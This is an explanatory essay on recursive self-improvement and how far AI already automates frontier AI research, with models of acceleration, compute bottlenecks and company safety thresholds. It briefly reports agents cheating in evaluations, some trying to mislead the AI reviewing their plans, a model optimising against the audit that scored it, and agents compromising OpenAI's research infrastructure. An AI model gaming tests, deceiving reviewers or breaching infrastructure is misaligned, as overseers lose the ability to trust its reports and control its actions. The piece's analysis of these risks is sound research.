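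| Route | How it could lead to ASI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | How far greater scale translates into greater ability |
| New paradigms | Researchers find very different architectures or training methods | Breakthroughs are hard to predict |
| Groups of agents | Many AGIs specialize and cooperate, like people in a large organization | Scientists understand little about how abilities emerge in such groups |
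| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | The process could explode or fizzle out |

Several routes could operate at once. Tim Genewein, the paper's first author, kept the same four routes in a November essay (Genewein 2026, in *What comes after AGI?*). Superintelligence therefore does not require RSI. For example, people could run millions of human-level systems at high speed, even if none of them ever built a successor alone.

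The paper also considers defining ASI as a system that would perform as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. This resembles the successor criterion's requirement that the system need no human help, but it covers all kinds of tasks. DeepMind's researchers think it could be a much higher standard than their own definition of ASI, so they would be even less likely to adopt it for AGI.

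But AGI need not come first in practice. The paper accepts that AI systems less capable than AGI can speed up AI research, which fits Kavukcuoglu's comments about his lab. A fully closed loop could also arrive before AGI in DeepMind's sense. AI research happens mostly on computers, and many of its results are easy to score, so AI might master it before it can match an ordinary person on most other cognitive tasks. Whether this will happen is an important question for forecasters, but they can ask it only if they define AGI and successor-building separately.

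### The "self" in self-improvement

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He quotes a technical paper's remark that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". That signal may come from outside the system, so where one draws the system's boundary affects what it appears able to do. He also doubts that many copies of one model can supply the variety the process needs. He compares them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the echoes turn into noise.

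DeepMind's footnote in *From AGI to ASI* says that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is "purely structural". It means only that the improvement process refers back to itself, so "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well. This is a good answer to the question of whether a successor is still the same being as its builder, because the process can continue either way. In *Compound Agents Agenda*, Gorbachev draws a related distinction between a model, whose capabilities he thinks lie mostly in its weights, and an agent, for which he thinks it is far from clear what would count as the self.

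However, the footnote doesn't settle where the system ends. Suppose one model proposes changes, another company's model grades them, and human experts write 200 new test tasks a month. If the system is only the model that proposes changes, it gets help from the other model and the experts. If the system includes both models, it gets help only from the experts. If it includes the experts too, it gets no outside help, but by that standard AI companies have been improving themselves for years. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) raises the possibility that AGI will arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any single model. In that case, the boundary may become even less obvious.

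Safety rules also need a boundary between routine AI development and true recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell the two apart and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. For the successor criterion, evaluators could list the system's parts before a test begins and count any judgment from a source not on the list as outside help.

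## The steps of building a successor and who does them now

To build a frontier model, a company chooses a research direction, designs experiments, writes the code, runs the experiments and interprets the results. It then commits computing power to a large training run, evaluates the resulting model and deploys it. A system that met the successor criterion would do all of this. In late 2026, AI does most of the work in the middle steps, while people still make most of the decisions at the beginning and end.

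| Step | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a direction | Suggests ideas | Set priorities and pick the problems |
| Design experiments | Designs them once the goal is fixed | Set the goal and the scoring |
| Write code | Writes most of it | Direct and review |
| Run experiments | Monitors and repairs many of them | Step in when agents get stuck |
| Interpret results | Analyzes data and proposes next steps | Decide which results to trust |
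| Commit compute | Little that companies have described | Make the decision |
| Evaluate the new model | Runs and grades many tests | Choose the tests and check their quality |
| Deploy it | Writes some of the software | Decide on the release |

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published data about their own staff. Both companies sell the models and benefit if they look capable, although both have also reported unfavorable results. Few of the figures are more recent than October, so they mostly leave out the newest models.

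### Choosing a direction

People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company sorted its coding agents' output by type of work. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. On its own, that share is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because a decision such as cancelling a project takes far less text than the code for one.

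Anthropic likewise thinks that people have an advantage, for now, in research taste. Baig and colleagues designed their TASTE test to measure this judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5 on their own, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about.

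The final test keeps only clear cases, in which a confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. Claude Fable 5 was the best model in the original study, scoring 60% at the highest reasoning effort and 48% at the lowest. Although instructed not to, the models tended to reward a proposal for closely answering the question that had prompted it. Their preferences also shifted, sometimes a lot, when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

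GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that scored below chance in Wang's November rerun, also produced the minimum spanning tree algorithm, so a model may be able to find an excellent idea without being able to rank a list of proposals. But TASTE measures agreement with ten researchers, not whether the proposals would have worked, so a model with better taste than the researchers could also score badly.

### Designing experiments

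Once people have fixed the goal and the scoring, AI can design the experiments itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The problem matters because people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and kept revising their approach. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

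share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap runs from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give a result of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, based on Anthropic's figure of $22 per agent-hour.

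The agents had far more working time than two people, who would work about 80 hours between them in a normal week. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the same approach on many more problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults found in AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and shared what they learned. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on tests the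 agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. But the contest was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how those ideas performed, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

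The scoring also favored the agents because they could keep changing a method until every test improved. Like Chojecki's scale, it used a geometric mean, so an idea scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model time, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

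Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human idea in each of 30 new runs and let them find their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well, which suggests that AI can choose a promising approach to a problem, even if people still choose the problem.

However, 98% of the agents' methods for stopping models from caving to users followed the same published approach. Two extra agents, which could proceed only with methods that an AI judge considered novel, produced more original ones. In an open-ended audit, the novel method tested reduced power seeking much more than the usual one but was worse at stopping models from caving to users.

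### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model that spring, as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the real figure was somewhat lower, and cites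 METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Some of the extra output is useful work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the time a person would have needed for it overstates how much sooner the next model will arrive. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

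OpenAI's data show how much human steering can lie behind code that an AI wrote. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

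The rates also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate, but the two companies sort tasks differently, so their rates aren't comparable. In May, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the company's most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude graded the sessions. An agent can also write a high share of the code with only a modest success rate, because it may write every line and still need three corrections.

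### Running experiments

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

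The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already spent years improving the code for large training runs, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The comparison with earlier models and with people is more meaningful, because they all start from the same code. It shows that Claude is far better than a skilled person at this kind of task, where the goal is fixed and a computer can score each attempt.

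AI also does much of the maintenance. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the sessions where colleagues help them troubleshoot experiments, and one team has stopped holding these sessions.

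By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. An hour of agent time isn't worth an hour of a researcher's, because an agent can spend it pursuing a bad idea. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had acquired many more chips as well, so AI doesn't account for all of the increase.

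The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing power a day on agents in August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

### Interpreting results

Part of a researcher's skill is noticing when an approach is failing and picking a better next step. To test Claude models on this, Anthropic examined sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken the session off course. It then showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the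 researcher had done.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher's decision could have been better, so these results don't show that the models had better judgment than the researchers. On 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

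Anthropic used the second set to check whether the judge simply favored suggestions from other Claude models. If it did, those models would have won often there too. The second set also helps estimate roughly how a model might do across a whole project. Suppose a model wins 64% of the time when the person has gone wrong and 20% when the person has chosen well. It would win more than half of all comparisons only if the person went wrong in at least about 68% of them (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Experienced researchers presumably go wrong less often than that.

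The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because the models were tested on the same 129 cases. But with a sample that size, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

### Committing compute to a large run

People still decide whether to start or stop a large training run. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. That summer it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

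On August 7 it tightened security again because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

These events don't show whether an AI could have made the decisions well, because people made them. A good reason to keep people in charge of this step is that the agents' behavior prompted the July shutdown, so an agent with authority over training would have been judging its own behavior.

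### Finishing, testing and releasing the new model

The August study includes an unusually direct test of whether an AI can help build a more capable one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's training for good behavior. Sonnet 5 had to create training data that would reduce all ten faults together. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one needed only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score for good behavior to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

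Sonnet 5 did a real but small part of the work of building a successor. The early model already existed, and people had chosen the ten faults and the method of testing. Sonnet 5 could create data but couldn't propose new training methods. It also spent the 60 hours trying to raise its score on the same automated audit that produced the 65%, so that figure may overstate the improvement. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

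AI also already runs much of the testing. In the audit, one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behavior, and a model grades the tested model's response. People still have to check that the tests are sound. Before accepting a benchmark for the main experiments, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers themselves.

One of their own checks could miss damage to a model. They rejected any training method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but with only 200 or 300 questions per test, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, yet every method passed. If each score had independently been as likely to rise as fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. An AI that relied on a check like this could make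 each successor slightly worse in some respect without noticing.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Usually the agent trained the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The agents had no control over the evaluation, but a system that built its own successor would need some control over it.

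At OpenAI, people decide whether to release the finished model. The agents lack the authority to make that decision, and they also lack some of the skill that deployment requires. They have a 25% success rate on inference and serving code, the software a new model needs to reach its users.

### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

OpenAI has set two public goals for automating this work. Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that the company might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a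 skilled researcher a few days.

This definition doesn't specify a success rate. The next month, by OpenAI's estimate, its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. In the six months to July, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length. The announcement is still defensible, because human interns need help too. But a company that required 90% success without intervention could conclude that the same agents didn't qualify as automated interns.

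As OpenAI describes it, the goal for 2028 also falls short of the successor criterion, because the automated researcher would work under human supervision. It could meet the criterion only if its supervisors never had to supply anything the system lacked.

Outside evaluators also see rapid progress (for example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But working as an employee remains harder for models than completing separate tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch's staff study AI but don't train frontier models, so the result is only indirect evidence about work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

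### How the remaining human work limits the pace

If AI does most of the steps quickly, the slow steps that remain determine the speed of the whole process. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up that share. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to nine, the other ten stay the same, and the project takes 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3. Even if AI did the 90 days' work instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speedup can't exceed ten.

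| Share of the work that AI makes instant | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Later gains in automation can therefore matter more than early ones. Automating the first half of the work doubles its speed, and so does going from 90% to 95%. For the same reason, a 52-fold speedup on one kind of task is weak evidence of how fast a company develops new models.

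Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers began producing much more code. Suppose an engineer used to spend four days writing code and one day reviewing it. If Claude wrote the code instantly, the engineer could get through five times as much by reviewing all week. If Claude's code took twice as long to review, the gain would drop to 2.5 times. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it merges. When the company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, so a company that dropped human review could not rely on these checks alone.

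Anthropic argues that progress could keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good taste, because setting the direction takes up only a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still had to do 5% of the work, the speedup could be at most 20 times. But their share may grow if they have to spend longer choosing among more experiments, and Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. AI could also make up for poor taste by trying more ideas, if it had enough computing power to test them.

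## When a closed loop speeds itself up

In a closed loop, AI builds its own successors without human help, but each round could still take longer than the last. AI progress therefore might not take off as soon as the loop closes, though many people expect it to, as Good did in 1965.

A closed loop can slow almost to a stop. Suppose an AI builds every successor alone, and each is 10% better than the one before. The first takes three months to build, but improvements become harder to find, so each later one takes twice as long as its predecessor. The fifth takes four years and the tenth takes 128 years.

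A loop that still depends on people can speed up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, though people were still setting the company's research priorities. A new method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI saw acceleration on three of its four measures around the time developers began training models to reason at length.

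Cunningham and colleagues therefore study self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs. A company that keeps adding staff and chips may move faster every year, but its acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with both held constant. The distinction matters for forecasts. If research doubles in speed once, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

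### Elasticity and the condition for acceleration

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If a farmer uses 1% more fertilizer, changes nothing else and harvests 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertilizer is 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues' basic model leaves aside the difference between narrow and broad capabilities and uses two main quantities. A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training methods improve, and C is the capability of the AI models. The improvement in A per year, written Ȧ, depends on A in two ways:

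- Directly (A → Ȧ). Good methods can help researchers find more, but they can also leave fewer easy discoveries. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1.
- Through capability (A → C → Ȧ). Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help to find further improvements. The strength of this route is the product of its two elasticities.

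Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two routes together exceed one:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here ε(Ȧ, C) means the elasticity of improvement with respect to capability, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The threshold is one because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level, Ȧ/A. If A rises by 1%, the growth rate falls if the yearly improvement rises by only 0.8% and goes up if it rises by 1.2%.

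The table works through two invented cases. In both, algorithmic efficiency starts out growing at 50% a year.

| | Illustration 1: fizzles | Illustration 2: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct elasticity, ε(Ȧ, A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Improvement to capability, ε(Ȧ, C) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Capability to efficiency, ε(C, A) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82 | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.14 |
| Growth rate after efficiency doubles once | 44% a year | 55% a year |
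| Growth rate after efficiency doubles ten times | 14% a year | 132% a year |

Efficiency keeps rising in the first case, but more and more slowly. Either case could involve a thousand human researchers or none, because the model only requires their number to stay the same. The elasticities can also change, so a loop could accelerate for a few years and then slow down.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

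To compare the condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They rearrange the condition into three numbers whose product must exceed one:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.
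- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5. This means that each doubling of efficiency adds roughly 4.5 ECI points.
- The gain in research productivity from one more ECI point. Nobody has measured this well, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

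Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain was 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration over this period.

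The 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure comes from people judging their own productivity. Labor is also only one input to research, so making people four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research.

The 15% requirement is uncertain too. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the requirement drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean a lower return to research and raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

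An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The gain would be 6% per point at first and 19% later, but the average over all 16 would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In their METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

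### Diminishing returns

Agents often find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck, which Cunningham and a colleague compare to stripping the low branches of an apple tree. Cunningham and colleagues point to a test that METR published in July, in which agents tried to make a small language model called NanoGPT train faster. Human contributors to the project needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1% of speedup. The agents were cheaper at first, but they made almost no further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results came from a single run, though other researchers have informally noticed the same pattern.

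This is good evidence against getting rapid progress by spending more on the same agents. It is much weaker evidence about better agents, which might find improvements that the current ones can't. In the model, spending and capability are separate inputs, so a loop that runs through capability can stay strong even when extra spending achieves nothing. According to Mowshowitz, METR's study of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns. The two findings are compatible if new models keep arriving before the old ones run out of improvements to find.

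Benchmarks can make agents look more useful than they are, because an improvement that helps only with a toy problem does not speed up the loop. METR (2026) warns that agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already refined.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and hiring a million AI researchers doesn't provide it. A shortage of chips may not matter much if careful thought can replace experiments, but otherwise the extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting.

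*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This elasticity is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, so a company can replace one with the other fairly easily. If it is below 1, they are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

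| | Raw compute version | Frontier experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need | Computing power of any kind | Experiments close to the size of the leading models |
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Compute and labor are | Substitutes | Complements |
| Software-only intelligence explosion | Plausible | Implausible |

The model does not allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

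The versions disagree because they interpret the same history differently. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending toward it, as one would expect if it can replace labor. But leading models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. If experiments of that size are what matter, companies spent more on compute because they couldn't replace it with labor.

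In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, a compute bottleneck weakens the link from capability to improvement, ε(Ȧ, C). If that link fell to zero in Illustration 2, the total would drop from 1.14 to 0.5. Acceleration would then require the direct elasticity alone to exceed one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

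Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no good figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A constant error in that ratio would do no harm, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could badly distort the frontier experiments version, which in effect assumes that the number of possible large experiments never changed.

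A randomized trial would be much better evidence. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute, then measure their progress. If doubling a team's researchers achieved nearly as much as doubling both its researchers and its chips, a bottleneck would be unlikely. Whitfill and Wu plan such trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it would be cheaper to vary AI labor instead of human labor, or to ask managers how much each kind of doubling would help.

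Deciding between the two versions would also require repeating the trial as leading models grew, to see whether researchers needed larger experiments each time. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, give some reason to expect that they would. They found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. But researchers may have concentrated on large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found more improvements that work at small scale.

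Even a real bottleneck could ease over time. A company with better models can earn more, buy more chips, and use them to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a longer version of their condition, but expect it to be slower than the software loop.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a measure that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Similarly, improvements in AI's research ability amplify themselves if each one leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next round. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number is

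R = χa / σ

The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder.

Apart from delays, this is very close to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, as Burtsev acknowledges. In both illustrations above, progress gets harder at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gain that gets through is 0.32 in the first, so R is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64, and 0.64 in the second, so R is 0.64 / 0.5 = 1.28.

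χ separates what AI could contribute from what reaches the next model. Operational closure differs from autonomy, since a company whose staff quickly check and adopt AI's ideas can have a higher χ than a fully automated one whose ideas mostly fail in testing. By Burtsev's measure, adding capable people to a closed loop could therefore push it over the threshold.

Burtsev also includes the time an improvement takes to produce better research. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, a small extra gain can double at most once every six months, however many researchers the company has. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time. He shows that capability can go to infinity by a certain date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. Many economic models predict that a strong enough loop would reach infinity in this way.

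He illustrates the point with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the acceleration ends with the sixth doubling. Speed then doubles every month, which is still very fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

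Improvements can also spread between companies. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads on average to 0.7 more improvements of the same size there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain amplification alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but the reproduction number for the two together is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Someone measuring only one company could miss this amplification.

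The reproduction number, R, can fall again as easy discoveries run out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* makes the similar point that a few generations of getting better at making improvements don't guarantee sustained acceleration. A loop can also save a lot of time without R crossing the threshold of 1. In Burtsev's simulations, which use invented values, AGI takes 24 years without feedback and superintelligence takes 96. With a weak loop whose R stays below 1, they take about 21 and 74 years. With the strongest loop he tried, superintelligence arrives less than six months after AGI.

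Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that R exceeds 1. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A feedback loop could have caused this. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research and unused computing power then produced gains together. If so, the faster progress would end once the company had caught up.

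### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development without causing a takeoff. He wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that is closed, produces bigger gains each time and loses no efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction will undermine all three, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

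One problem Lambert sees is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score isn't always more useful. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers that people were excited about AutoML, software that searched for better model designs, during his doctorate, but it never changed his job.

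Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle to rapid improvement is that companies will struggle to direct huge numbers of agents at one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 tasks for agents every day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. By Amdahl's law, the work that people can't hand over to agents limits how much the whole project can speed up. A smaller obstacle is that managers will always argue over who gets the chips.

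The best reply is that a loop can lose much of each gain and still accelerate. In Burtsev's formula, losing half of every gain makes χ 0.5, and R still exceeds 1 if a is more than twice σ. The loop doesn't have to be closed either, since people can do some of the work in both Burtsev's model and Cunningham and colleagues'. Lambert's requirement that gains get bigger each time is closer to what matters, and friction prevents this only if it outweighs the advantages of better models.

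Some of the friction may also be temporary. One reader asked Lambert whether it was structural or would fade as models learned to divide up research themselves. A model that could do this would not need a person to invent 400 tasks a day. Another reader asked whether much research could become easy to verify, since agents already do well at work that is. Managers might also ration chips less tightly if the research saved more than it cost. For example, if agents used $10 million of computing power to find a method that cut a $1 billion annual bill by 5%, they would save $50 million a year.

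This reply shows that acceleration is possible, but not that the gains are large enough. Lambert's doubts about narrow research are harder to answer, because better models may keep refining existing methods without finding the next major one. The mathematical discoveries since March weaken the claim that AI can't have important new ideas, though ideas about training take longer and cost more to check than proofs.

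The doubling at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like "a huge step" as AI improved every part of the development process, and a large one-time speedup would fit that prediction. His view would be hard to defend if each new model increased research productivity by more than the previous one did, with staff and computing power held constant.

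## Company thresholds and outside measurements of AI-driven research

People need warning of automated research while they can still act on it, so AI companies have put thresholds for AI R&D into their safety frameworks, the policies for when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. Most of these thresholds would be reached well before a closed loop, when AI has made a company's research much faster but people may still be in charge. By November 2026, Anthropic was close enough to its own threshold that it and METR disagreed about whether the company had already crossed it.

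### What the thresholds measure

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases it, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

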